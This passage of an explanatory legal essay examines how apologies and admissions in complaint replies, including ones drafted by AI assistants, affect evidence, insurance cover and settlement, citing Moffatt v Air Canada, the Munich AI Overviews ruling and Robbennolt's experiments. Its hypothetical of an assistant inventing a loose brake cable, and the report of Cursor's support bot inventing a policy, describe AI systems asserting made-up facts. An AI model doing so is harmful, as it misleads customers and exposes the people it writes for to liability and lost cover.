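The heading is useful because the rule covers later messages until one party labels one as open, according to St John's Chambers' *Without Prejudice Communications* (2018). A judge can read this email, so the owner must be able to support "about a third". The wholesaler may also say that the owner accepted the other two-thirds by complaining about only some of the pads. The owner could reduce that risk by adding that he does not admit owing anything, but he should not claim that all the pads were faulty when he knows they weren't.

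Small payments need the same care as wording, since part-payment can also restart the time limit. In the Estates Gazette's *Bradford & Bingley plc v Ashcroft*, a borrower agreed to pay £10 a month towards a shortfall while reserving his objection that the lender had sold the house too cheaply. He later argued that the claim was out of time, and lost his appeal. An assistant that offers the wholesaler "£50 now as a gesture of goodwill" could therefore cause the time limit to restart despite the careful wording of both emails.

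### Adding the label by habit

Lawyers so often put "without prejudice" on their letters that an assistant may treat it as a standard heading for any dispute. The owner may then believe that nothing in the email can count against him, and write more freely. He might add that he had always meant to pay the invoice, which is the kind of remark that the second version does not protect.

The label can also keep an email that the sender needs out of evidence. Suppose the owner had complained about the pads within a week of delivery, and an assistant had headed the complaint "without prejudice". Five years later, the email would be his best evidence that he had not invented the fault to avoid paying. He could argue that it was never an attempt to settle and that the label was a mistake, but the heading would weaken his argument. If the email had also proposed a discount to settle the matter, the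 rule might apply. He could not then waive the protection without the other side's agreement, because it belongs to both sides.

The same problem could arise with the customer who broke her wrist. The owner could write "We are sorry you were hurt" and offer to pay for an independent inspection of the bicycle without admitting anything harmful. If she refused the inspection and sued, he would want the judge to see that he had offered it promptly. Marking the reply "without prejudice" would make it sound colder and might keep it from the judge, even when the judge was deciding who should pay the costs.

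## Insurance clauses that forbid admissions: Terry v Trafalgar

Marking an email "without prejudice" may keep it from a judge, but it does not change the sender's agreement with his insurer. Liability insurance pays valid claims against the policyholder, and policies often include a no-admission clause, which forbids him from accepting blame or promising money without the insurer's consent. If he breaks the clause, he may have to pay the claim himself.

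*Terry v. Trafalgar Insurance Company Ltd* (1970), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, concerned a motorist who admitted liability, aloud and in writing, on the day of his accident. His insurance policy provided that "No liability shall be admitted" to third parties, such as another driver. The English judge had to consider whether this clause was contrary to public policy and whether the admission had left the insurer worse off. The law report's opening summary lists these questions without the answers, but lawyers generally cite the case as a win for the insurer, which would mean the motorist had no cover. The case was decided in the Mayor's and City of London Court, a lower court whose decisions do not bind other judges, so it is more useful as an illustration than as an authority.

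### What the clauses forbid

Motor insurers in Britain still use very similar wording. Hiscox (2024) requires its customers to "not admit responsibility or make any offer of payment without our prior agreement". Under Policy Expert's *Car insurance policy wording* (2026), customers "must not admit fault or make any offer, promise or payment" unless the insurer has first agreed in writing. Its instructions for what to do after an accident are stricter: "do not apologise or admit fault". Covéa Insurance's *Motor Fleet Policy* (2025) forbids admissions of liability and tells drivers not to discuss at the scene who was at fault.

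The bicycle shop would need public liability insurance, not motor insurance, but it should expect a similar clause. The law firm Deneys describes an English case in which the policy barred any "admission, offer, promise, payment or indemnity" by or on behalf of the policyholder without written consent, and it calls these terms familiar.

The equivalent American clause, which lawyers call the voluntary-payments condition, is narrower. It appears in the standard form CG 00 01, which is the most widely used general liability form in the United States, according to Argo Group's *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020). AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024), a policy issued to neighbourhood associations in Kirkland, Washington, includes the form in full. Except for first aid, an insured may "voluntarily make a payment, assume any obligation, or incur any expense" without the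 insurer's consent only at its own cost.

The shop's sentence "We are sorry you were hurt" admits no fault and offers no money, so it would breach only a policy that forbids all apologies. "We will cover your costs" promises payment, which the British clauses forbid. Under the American clause, the shop would have to pay those costs itself. "We take full responsibility" plainly breaches the British clauses, and an American insurer could argue that the shop assumed an obligation by saying it.

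"We are sorry we left the brake cable loose" is the hardest to classify. It admits fault, so it would breach a clause worded like Policy Expert's. Under a clause that forbids only admissions of liability, the owner could argue that he had admitted a fact without conceding legal liability. A New Zealand judge accepted a similar distinction in a case reported in *Third Party Risk*, from the newspaper archive Papers Past. The motorist, Minson, had acknowledged to the police that he was at fault, and the judge held that this was not an admission of liability within the meaning of the statute. The American condition does not mention admissions, but the same form requires the policyholder to cooperate in the defence, and an insurer might argue that volunteering a damaging fact breaches that requirement.

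### Why insurers want to answer first

An insurer that will have to pay a claim wants to decide whether to contest it. Policy Expert reserves the right to defend or settle any claim, to choose the solicitor, and to admit negligence on its customer's behalf. Without this control, a policyholder could concede claims at the insurer's expense. The bicycle shop's owner would like to keep his customer, and if his policy covers her claim, conceding it costs him little beyond the excess (the first part of a claim, which he pays himself) and perhaps a higher premium.

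The policyholder may also be wrong. If he writes that the cable was loose, the insurer must persuade a judge that its own customer misdescribed his workshop. In England, the insurer may first have to ask permission to withdraw the admission, if the email counts as a notice under the 2023 rules. Insurers therefore have more reason to worry about early admissions than they did when the motorist wrote his letter.

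Insurers' own representatives make careless admissions too. A judgment published by The National Archives describes a letter in which claims handlers wrote to the other side about an incident "for which our policyholder was responsible" and said they wished to "minimise any inconvenience". They probably meant to be courteous, and a drafting assistant asked for warmth can produce similar wording. The claimants later argued that the letter admitted liability.

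A policyholder may be unable to undo such a mistake. In the case that Deneys describes, the insurer admitted liability and the court refused to let the policyholder withdraw the admission. The policyholder relied on the no-admission clause, but the court easily rejected that argument because an insurer does not need its own written consent. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3818240* concerns a driver, Miss S, whose insurer at first accepted that a collision was her fault and then tried to retract. The other insurer refused, and when Miss S claimed for her own injury, the other driver relied on the admission as proof that she was liable. The clause restricts who may make admissions but does not ensure that they are accurate.

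### When a breach defeats the claim

In England the result depends first on whether the clause is a condition precedent, a term that the policyholder must satisfy before the insurer has to pay. In *Pioneer Concrete (UK) Ltd v National Employers Mutual General Insurance Association Ltd* (1985), Mr Justice Bingham held that an insurer relying on breach of a condition precedent does not have to show prejudice. The case concerned a duty to notify the insurer immediately of accidents and claims, but the principle covers any condition precedent, including one against admissions.

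Policyholders can easily miss that a clause is a condition precedent, because one general sentence elsewhere in the policy may give every condition that status. The legal adviser of the trade magazine *Commercial Motor* warned that lay people often did not appreciate this. The insurer still has to prove the breach. A judge quoted in legalguide.ie's *Insurance Policies I* regarded that as a fundamental principle of insurance law, which only very clear wording could displace.

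If the clause is an ordinary term, the insurer has a much weaker defence. In *Alfred McAlpine plc v BAI (Run-Off) Limited* (BAILII, 2000), the policy required notice "as soon as possible", with full details. The insurer argued that this requirement was a condition precedent. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Waller disagreed and held that a breach could defeat a claim only if its consequences were serious enough. The court narrowed even that possibility in *Friends Provident v Sirius* (2005). An insurer in this position can now generally recover only the loss it proves the breach caused.

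Suppose the shop's owner has sent the sentence about the cable and the insurer has paid the customer £1,400. If the cable was loose, the customer would probably have won anyway, and the admission cost the insurer little. If an inspection would have shown that the cable was tight, the admission may have cost the insurer the whole £1,400. An insurer with a condition precedent could refuse to pay in either case, but one with an ordinary term would have a good argument only in the second. A fault invented by an assistant therefore puts the owner's cover at greater risk than one he knows about and admits.

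### Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015

Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 softened the English rules for some terms. It applies if complying with the term, such as a requirement to fit a burglar alarm, would tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the circumstances in which it happened. So a broken burglar alarm would not normally excuse an insurer from paying for flood damage.

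Section 11 probably does not help the bicycle shop's owner, even though an email sent after the accident could not have made the brakes fail. The section may not cover a no-admission clause, because such a clause governs how a claim is handled and does not make accidents less likely. If it does, the insurer could reply that the relevant loss under a liability policy is the shop's legal liability to the customer, not her fall, and that the email made a finding of liability more likely. An insurer can also exclude the section from a business policy if it does so clearly, but not from a consumer policy.

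Policy Expert uses similar language in a general condition that applies to every term of its car policy. The insurer may refuse or reduce a claim if meeting the condition would normally have reduced the loss, unless the customer proves that the breach would not have increased the risk of the loss. A driver who apologised at the roadside could make the same argument about what "the loss" means.

Motor insurance also protects the injured person more than the shop's insurance does. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, an insurer providing compulsory motor cover cannot refuse to compensate a victim because of something the driver did after the accident, though the policy may let it recover the money from the driver. The bicycle customer has no such protection. If the shop became insolvent, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 would let her claim directly against its insurer, but the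 insurer could generally use the same defences against her as against the shop. In *Daniel Makin v The Restaurant Muse Limited & Ors*, a man who said he had been assaulted used this Act to bring a company's public liability insurer into his lawsuit, and the insurer denied that it had to cover the company. An email admitting fault could therefore leave the customer worse off, because it might give the insurer a reason not to pay her when the shop cannot.

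### America and Australia

American states disagree about whether an insurer must show prejudice before it can enforce the voluntary-payments condition. In *Lennar v. Markel* (2013), a housebuilder offered, without its insurer's consent, to replace defective cladding on its customers' homes. The Supreme Court of Texas made the insurer pay because the settlements had not prejudiced the insurer. In *Travelers v. Stresscon* (2016), the Supreme Court of Colorado did not require prejudice and enforced the condition against a concrete contractor that had settled a claim on its own.

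Section 54 of the Insurance Contracts Act 1984, which applies throughout Australia, generally prevents an insurer from refusing a claim merely because of something the policyholder did after taking out the policy. The insurer can only reduce the payment by an amount that fairly represents the harm to its interests. Stricter rules apply if the act could have caused the loss, which an apology written afterwards could not. A shop in Sydney might therefore lose nothing if it truthfully admitted leaving the cable loose, but might lose the whole payment if the admission it sent was invented.

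If New South Wales's apology statute prevents the customer from using the shop's acceptance of fault in a lawsuit, the insurer will find it harder to show that the acceptance cost it anything. Under an English condition precedent, the shop would still be in breach even if the apology were kept out of the lawsuit. In *Apologies and liability*, the Australian lawyers Darcey and Klapsis still advise anyone unsure of the wording to consult their medical indemnity insurer first, because an apology that amounts to an admission could affect the policy.

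### Laws that protect the policy as well

Some legislatures have dealt with insurance directly. Under Ontario's *Apology Act, 2009*, an apology does not "void, impair or otherwise affect" insurance cover, whatever the policy provides. The Act defines an apology to include words that admit fault. LAWPRO Magazine's *The Apology Act 2009* (2009), published by a company that insures lawyers, described this protection in the year it became law. RCDSO's *The Apology Act, 2009*, guidance from the regulator of Ontario's dentists, lists loss of malpractice protection among the fears that discourage practitioners from apologising, and describes the Act as an attempt to remove some of these fears.

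Ontario is typical of Canada. Every Canadian apology statute that the Hong Kong Department of Justice (2015) identified in its survey of foreign laws protected insurance cover. Hong Kong then did the same. Section 10 of the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Apology Ordinance* (2017) preserves cover "despite anything to the contrary in any rule of law or agreement", even if the policy is older than the law. The Ordinance also applies to apologies made on a person's behalf. In a briefing published by the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2017), officials explained that people commonly feared an insurer would use a no-admission clause against them.

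In one respect, Hong Kong law protects an apologizer's insurance cover more strongly than their position in court. Conventus Law (2017) explains that a judge may, in exceptional cases, admit a statement of fact from an apology as evidence, but the statement still counts as part of the apology for insurance purposes. If "we left the brake cable loose" were the only evidence for the customer's claim, the shop might lose the case and still keep its cover.

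Neither law clearly protects a promise to pay. A sample apology in a talk published by the University of Hong Kong (HKU, 2018) begins "I'm so sorry; it's my fault that you are injured" and ends with a promise of compensation. The Ordinance defines an apology as an expression of regret, sympathy or benevolence, including any part that admits fault or states a fact. A promise of money does neither, so an insurer could argue that "will cover your costs" falls outside section 10. The policyholder would have to reply that the promise was an expression of benevolence. Ontario's definition includes any words "indicating contrition", which gives the policyholder a slightly better argument. Even in Ontario, a judge may separate an apology from the words around it. Mondaq's *Are we allowed to apologize or not* describes a 2016 Ontario case, *Coles v. Takata*, about questioning a party to find out which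 parts of a statement are really an apology, and recommends consulting the insurer before apologizing.

### The gap in England

The English statute on apologies has no such provision, and several respondents raised this when the government consulted on reform in 2024. One told the Ministry of Justice that a new law should deal with the risk of an apology invalidating an organisation's insurance. A few, acting for claimants and defendants, cited the same risk as a reason not to copy Scotland. They pointed out that an admission of fault could breach a no-admission clause, which in some cases might be enough for the insurer to refuse to pay. Others thought that following Scotland would remove the worry about cover.

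Scotland's Act may not protect a business whose insurer refuses to pay because of an apology. A shop in Dumfries could argue that the insurer can't rely on the email to prove a breach, because the Act bans using an apology against the person who made it. But a judge might decide that the Act covers only the dispute with the injured person. Ontario's protection is more direct because it expressly overrides the policy.

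Insurers themselves told the ministry that any new law should unambiguously prevent apologies from voiding policies. Many respondents, both insurers and others, named insurance as one of the main reasons institutions hesitate to apologise to survivors of abuse, and suggested that mentioning vicarious liability in the statute would help. It would help only indirectly, because it could reassure an institution that an apology does not make it liable, but its insurer could still rely on a policy clause that forbids admissions.

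### Whether the clauses silence honest people

The New Zealand judge feared that, if Minson's insurer were right, no motorist who believed himself in the wrong could safely give the police an honest statement without the insurer's consent. A driver would have to suppress "impulses of courtesy, chivalry, honesty, or even self-defence", as Papers Past records. Officials in British Columbia made a similar complaint before the province changed its law. In a passage quoted by the Hong Kong Department of Justice, they wrote that lawyers generally advised clients not to apologise, partly because of the consequences for insurance.

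Insurers can answer that most no-admission clauses allow expressions of sympathy, and that someone who has just had an accident or received an angry email is in a poor position to judge who was at fault. Other policyholders also pay, through their premiums, for claims that an insurer could have defended. This answer is strong when the admission is a guess, as when an assistant writes that a mechanical fault was to blame and nobody has checked. It is much weaker when a driver truthfully admits jumping a red light and three witnesses saw it happen. The insurer would have had to pay anyway, but if the clause is a condition precedent, it can refuse to pay because its customer truthfully admitted fault.

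It is unclear how often insurers refuse to pay for this reason. The critics' evidence is mostly about fear, which blunt instructions such as "do not apologise" probably increase. The Medical Protection Society, which protects its members against claims, gives the opposite advice. In its *Consultation response to proposals to reform the Law of Apologies* (2024), it says that it encourages doctors and dentists to apologise when things have gone wrong, "regardless of fault", and tells them that an apology is not an admission of liability. It also points out that it is not an insurance company, so its advice is no guide to a commercial policy.

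Australia's approach seems the fairest of those described here. It protects the driver at the red light and still makes a policyholder bear the cost of an admission that lost a winnable case.

### What the owner could lose

The English shop's owner has a real chance of losing his cover if he sends "We take full responsibility and will cover your costs" without his insurer's consent. If his policy makes the clause forbidding admissions a condition precedent, the insurer may not need to show that the email harmed it. An injury claim can also grow if a wrist heals badly, and he would then face much more than £1,400 without insurance.

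The same sentence could cause trouble even where a statute protects apologies. In Sydney, a court might refuse to treat "We take full responsibility" as an admission of liability if it was part of an apology, but the owner would still have broken his agreement with the insurer. Section 54 would then determine what he lost. In Toronto, his acceptance of fault should not affect his cover, but he could still have to argue about the promise.

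Kind gestures that admit nothing can also breach the clause. An offer to refund the service fee is an offer of payment. Read literally, so is an offer to pay for an independent inspection of the bicycle. Either might be sensible, and an insurer might agree to it, but the owner should ask first. Heading the offer "without prejudice" would not help, because the clause forbids making an offer without consent, even if no judge ever sees it.

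The owner also has a duty to notify his insurer, which a drafting assistant could easily overlook when he asks only for a warm reply. Hiscox requires customers to report as soon as possible anything that may result in a claim, and to pass on correspondence about it. A shop with similar terms would have to send its insurer the customer's email about her wrist, even if the shop's reply admitted nothing.

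## Whose statement it is when software wrote it: Moffatt v Air Canada

A shop owner who loses his insurance cover over one sentence may want to argue that he didn't write it. Air Canada made a similar argument about its website's chatbot before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and lost (Rivers, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

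Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", and gave no reason. Taken literally, this argument would also have excused the airline for what its human staff told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes those words as the airline's own, but they are Rivers's paraphrase.

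Rivers called the argument "remarkable". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money by. The award was 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so he seems to have awarded $10 too little.)

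The chatbot never apologised or accepted fault. In a February 2023 email, however, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Rivers mentions the email but does not rely on it when he finds the airline negligent. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the admission added little to what Moffatt could already prove.

*Moffatt* is also weak authority. In an email to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. The tribunal may accept evidence that a court would exclude, so Rivers did not have to consider hearsay. The case also involved a false statement that led a customer to spend money. The bicycle customer does not rely on "We left the brake cable loose" in that way, because her accident has already happened, though she might rely on "We will cover your costs" by, for example, paying for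 private physiotherapy.

Applying the decision to admissions of fault is therefore a modest inference. If an airline is responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, a shop will struggle to disown an email sent from its own address.

### Google's "own statements"

A German court reached a similar result in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for false claims about two publishers. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the software had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and linked them to scams. None of the pages the software cited made that connection.

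The court called the overviews Google's "own statements" because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims that were not in the sources, and because Google alone controlled the system. Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this because a reader could understand the overview without opening anything else. They ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

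*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary and the theory of liability as new. That theory may not last, since Google said on 12 June that it planned to appeal the ruling (Foo, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, Reuters, 2026). Earlier that month, in a different context, a Berlin court took the opposite view and treated AI Overviews as one more kind of search result (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, The Decoder, 2026).

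The Munich case did not involve an apology either, and it concerned damage to reputations rather than evidence of fault. Google had also built the software and published the results itself, whereas the bicycle shop uses somebody else's software. On the court's reasoning about control, the statement would, if anything, be the developer's. The court's reasoning about how readers understand the text suggests it is the shop's, because the customer receives an email signed by the owner and has no reason to think anyone else is speaking. The German law firm SKW Schwarz summarises the principle as making a provider liable for any output that people understand as the provider's own statement, as if the provider had written it.

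### Read, unread and unreviewed

American evidence law addresses more directly the question of who made a statement. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's statements from the ban on hearsay, and whether the email counts as the owner's statement under that rule could depend on what the owner did with the draft. None of the American decisions below involved an email written by AI, so applying them to the shop is an inference.

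The easy case is an owner who reads, approves and signs the draft before sending it. The email should count both as his own statement and as one he adopted, under parts (A) and (B) of the rule in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*. It does not matter that software chose the words, just as it would not matter if another person had.

If he sends the draft unread, he has a better argument, but probably still a losing one. Justia's *Transbay Auto Serv. v. Chevron* (2015) summarises a Ninth Circuit decision in which the buyer of a San Francisco petrol station claimed Chevron had overcharged it. The jury awarded the buyer almost half a million dollars without seeing an outside appraisal that valued the station higher than either side's own appraisal did. The buyer's president had given the outside appraisal to a lender to get a loan. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Transbay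 Auto Service, Inc. v. Chevron USA, Inc*, he said he had not read it.

The appeal court ordered a new trial. It held that a party adopts a document by acting in line with its contents, for instance by using it to get a loan, even without having looked at them. Someone who passes a document on as a "mere messenger" does not adopt it.

The owner could argue that the president needed a valuation to get his loan, while he wanted only a polite reply and had no use for the statement about a loose cable. But the appraisal was openly another person's work, whereas the email has the owner's name at the bottom. He also sent it to keep a customer, so he was hardly just passing on someone else's words. Midpage's *Transbay Auto Service, Inc. v. Chevron USA Inc* (2015) lists an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Sea-Land v. Lozen*, as showing that someone can adopt a memorandum by incorporating it into another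 message. Pasting an assistant's paragraph into an email looks very similar.

Suppose the owner connects an AI agent to the shop's inbox and lets it answer complaints without showing him the replies. Part (C) of the rule covers statements by "a person whom the party authorized" to speak on the subject. According to teaching notes from Indiana University, courts usually apply this part to companies and are more likely to insist on explicit authority when the party is an individual.

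Part (D), on agents and employees, applies even if the speaker had no authority to make admissions. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a lorry driver who hits a car and says, "I'm sorry. I should not have been drinking." Many older courts would not have allowed this as evidence against his employer, because nobody had authorised him to speak for the employer. Part (D) allows it. If software counts as an agent, its owner cannot keep an admission out of evidence by showing that he told the software to answer complaints but never to accept blame.

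It is unclear whether software counts. Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. But part (C) refers to a person, and *Authenticity on Trial*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, explains that the hearsay rule assumes a human speaker. Courts have therefore treated the output of machines, such as a blood-testing device, as not hearsay. If a judge took that approach to the agent's email, the customer would not need part (C) or (D), because there would be no hearsay objection. Kilpatrick warns that this would turn the requirement of a human speaker into a loophole, since generative AI makes assertions that are often "optimized for plausibility rather than truth".

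The customer could also argue, as Rivers reasoned about the chatbot, that the agent is just part of how the shop communicates. A judge would then have several grounds for admitting the email as evidence, and the owner would need to answer each one.

### "The AI wrote that"

This explanation is unlikely to keep the sentence out of evidence, but it could make the sentence count for less. The argument seems untested. It is strongest for a statement of fact that nobody at the shop knew to be true, because such a statement is useful only if it is based on some knowledge. When Poos wrote that the wolf had bitten the boy, he had at least talked to people who were there. An assistant that writes that a cable was loose, based only on general information about bicycles, has no information about this bicycle.

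The Munich judges made a related point when they refused to give AI-generated opinions full free-speech protection. They wrote that such an opinion is "the result of an algorithm", not a conviction that anyone has acquired. The shop's lawyer could say the same about the cable, but he should expect the reply that the court still held Google responsible for what the algorithm produced.

The explanation works less well if the owner read the draft. He knows his workshop, and the customer's solicitor will ask why he left the sentence in unless he believed it. "I was in a hurry" is plausible, but an owner who had admitted the truth and later regretted it would say the same. An owner who sent the email unread avoids that question, if the judge believes him. If an agent sent the message without review, he may be able to use the system's records to prove that nobody saw it.

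He could also lose because of those records. If the agent had access to the shop's job sheets, and one of them says "rear cable not tightened, customer waiting", then the agent was summarising a mechanic's note. The note is then the real evidence, and it doesn't matter much who wrote the email.

### Taking it back

In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes programming software, told a customer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the bot had invented the policy. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that the answer had come from "a front-line AI support bot". By then the story had spread across two internet forums.

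With a correction like Truell's, a business tells customers to stop relying on the mistake. If the bicycle shop promptly withdraws "We will cover your costs", the customer will find it harder to justify spending money in reliance on it afterwards. The shop will still have to answer for what she spent before the withdrawal.

A correction helps less with the admission about the cable, which stays in evidence. But if the owner sends it the next morning, before the customer has hired a solicitor, his explanation is much more believable than one he first gives at trial. In an American court, the timing can also affect whether the correction is admissible. A party usually cannot use his own earlier statements to prove that he is right, but Rule 801 makes an exception when he testifies and the other side suggests that he has recently made up his story. A prompt correction could then show that he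 said the same thing from the start, provided that he wrote it before he had a motive to invent it.

The correction must also be true. The owner can safely write that nobody had inspected the bicycle when the email went out. If he writes that the cable was tight, he has replaced one unchecked claim with another. In England, a correction alone might not withdraw the first email if it counted as a notice of admission.

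A court may still grant an injunction after the words have been deleted. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google was no longer showing the disputed texts. An English translation of the judgment from PPC Land (2026) records that later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court granted the injunction because Google had not given a formal undertaking with a penalty attached and its software could produce the same claims again. A shop that corrects one email but leaves its agent running on the same instructions has a similar problem.

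### Prompts and discarded drafts

The owner's best evidence that software added the mention of the cable is his conversation with the assistant. His instruction, "Reply, make it warm, say we're looking into it", contains no admission of fault, and the cable first appears in the draft below it.

A different prompt could lose the owner the case. Suppose he typed, "Dan thinks he forgot to tighten the cable. Leave that out and keep it friendly." The resulting email admits nothing, but the prompt is the owner's own statement, and the customer could use it against him in an American court if she obtained it.

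Two American doctrines might stop her. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared in anticipation of litigation. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite conclusions on whether these doctrines cover conversations with AI.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a New York judge let prosecutors read about 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Heppner, accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Rakoff found no attorney-client privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them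 to third parties, including regulators. He also found that the documents were not work product, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. He left open what would follow if a lawyer had told a client to use Claude.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Michigan Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) refused to give the companies Warner was suing everything about her use of AI in the case, which she was bringing without a lawyer. He ruled that they had asked too late, that the material was at best marginally relevant, and that it was her work product. He held that using ChatGPT did not waive work-product protection, since only disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, does so. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He agreed with Warner that the companies' theory would destroy the protection in "nearly every modern drafting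 environment".

The two judges disagreed about whom the work-product doctrine protects. Rakoff thought it protects lawyers' thinking, so a client working alone can't claim it. Patti relied on the federal civil rule, which covers documents prepared by a party or its representative. His reading fits the civil rule's words better, and a dispute over a bicycle would be a civil case.

Judges in later civil cases have mostly agreed with Patti. According to Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, a Texas judge protected a company's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate* on 3 June, although the company had lawyers, but ordered it to hand over some pages that were not work product. The next day, in *Assini*, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a man's entire account. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* (2026) counts at least eight opinions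 in about four months, all from trial-level judges, and no appeal court had reviewed any of them.

Even Patti's approach may not protect a routine complaint reply. In the same order, he shielded two internal reports because the company's investigators had prepared them in anticipation of litigation "as opposed to the ordinary course of business". Shops answer complaints in the ordinary course of business. An owner replying to a customer who has a broken wrist and wants £1,400 could say that he already expected a lawsuit, but if he was only trying to keep her as a customer, she could probably obtain his prompts. Standing instructions for an agent whose replies nobody reviews look even less like preparation for a lawsuit. If they include "always take responsibility", they would also undermine any claim that the software added the admission on its own.

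English courts are not bound by these rulings and protect documents of this kind only if litigation was the main reason for creating them, which is hard to show for a friendly email.

An owner who wants to blame the assistant will have to produce the conversation himself, and he can't expect to show the judge one helpful prompt and withhold the rest. He also shouldn't delete the conversation. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that it had nothing to contradict Moffatt's figure. A judge might draw a similar inference about an owner who no longer has the chat but says the AI wrote the sentence.

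## What is lost when the apology is left out

An assistant could avoid most of these problems by removing every apology from its drafts. The bicycle shop's customer would then receive something like "Thank you for your email. We are looking into the matter and will respond in due course." This reply contains no admission or promise of money, and would not upset an insurer. But it doesn't mention her broken wrist, and experiments on settlement give some reason to think that a better apology would make the dispute easier to end. Some senders could not lawfully send such a reply, because they have to apologise or say what went wrong.

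### The cyclist's apology

Jennifer Robbennolt, a law professor at the University of Illinois, published two experiments on apologies and settlement in 2003. In the first, 145 university employees imagined that a neighbour had hit them with her bicycle while they were walking. The neighbour had been riding fast and reaching for a water bottle, and had almost hit someone else shortly before. The collision broke the pedestrian's arm, which needed surgery and a pin. The neighbour offered to pay the out-of-pocket costs, and the participants said whether they would accept.

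Some participants read that the cyclist did not apologise. Others read that she said "I am so sorry that you were hurt" and hoped they would feel better soon. A third group read that she also said the accident was all her fault, and that she had been going too fast and not watching where she was going.

| The cyclist's apology | Inclined to accept | Inclined to reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
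| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Accepting fault | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The fault-accepting apology did best, but only about 20 people read each of these three versions. The difference between 52% and 73% is therefore only four or five people, and the comparison between accepting and rejecting narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is stronger that the sympathy-only apology left people undecided. It reduced outright rejections as well as acceptances, so it may have kept some negotiations open.

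The participants also rated the cyclist and her offer on five-point scales. After a fault-accepting apology, they thought she felt more regret, had behaved less badly and would be more careful in future, and they were less angry with her. Although the offer was the same, they rated how well it made up for their injuries at 3.55, compared with 2.52 when she had not apologised. A sympathy-only apology made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

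Robbennolt's second experiment, with 361 people, varied the seriousness of the injury and the strength of the evidence against the cyclist. In the version with the milder injury, the pedestrian had a slight concussion and some scratches. In the version with weaker evidence, one witness thought the cyclist was going a little too fast, and the pedestrian had not been paying attention.

This time the apology had no significant effect on whether people accepted the offer, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 73%. It still affected what they thought of the cyclist. Accepting fault generally improved their opinion of her, while the effect of sympathy alone depended on the circumstances:

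- When the injury was serious, people who received only sympathy held the cyclist more responsible and thought the offer less likely to make up for the harm.
- When the evidence against her was strong, they felt less sympathy for her and thought she was less likely to be careful in future.
- When the injury was minor or the evidence was weaker, they considered a sympathy-only apology more adequate than none.

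A broken wrist is a fairly serious injury, which is a reason for the bicycle shop to offer more than sympathy. But nobody yet knows why the brakes failed, so "We are sorry you were hurt" is probably a reasonable first reply. It could start to sound evasive if an inspection found a loose cable and the shop still said nothing more.

The experiments do not support having an assistant guess what the user did wrong. The cyclist knew how fast she had been riding, and her apology matched the account of the accident that participants had read. They never had to react to an apology for something that turned out not to have happened.

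In *Apologies and Settlement Levers* (2006), Robbennolt later studied the sums people have in mind when they negotiate, such as the least they would accept and the amount they hope to get. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that she surveyed more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury, and that apologies generally reduced their financial demands. Apologies that accepted fault had more effect than those that expressed only sympathy. If the bicycle customer would settle for £1,000 after a decent apology but wants £1,400 without one, leaving out the apology costs the shop £400, though a real customer may not behave like someone answering a survey.

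Summaries of this research sometimes overstate it. According to *The Benefits of Saying You're Sorry* in strategy+business, a 2010 article by Robbennolt "proves it never hurts to say you're sorry". But in her earlier experiments, sympathy alone sometimes made people think worse of the cyclist.

### More lawsuits under the apology statutes

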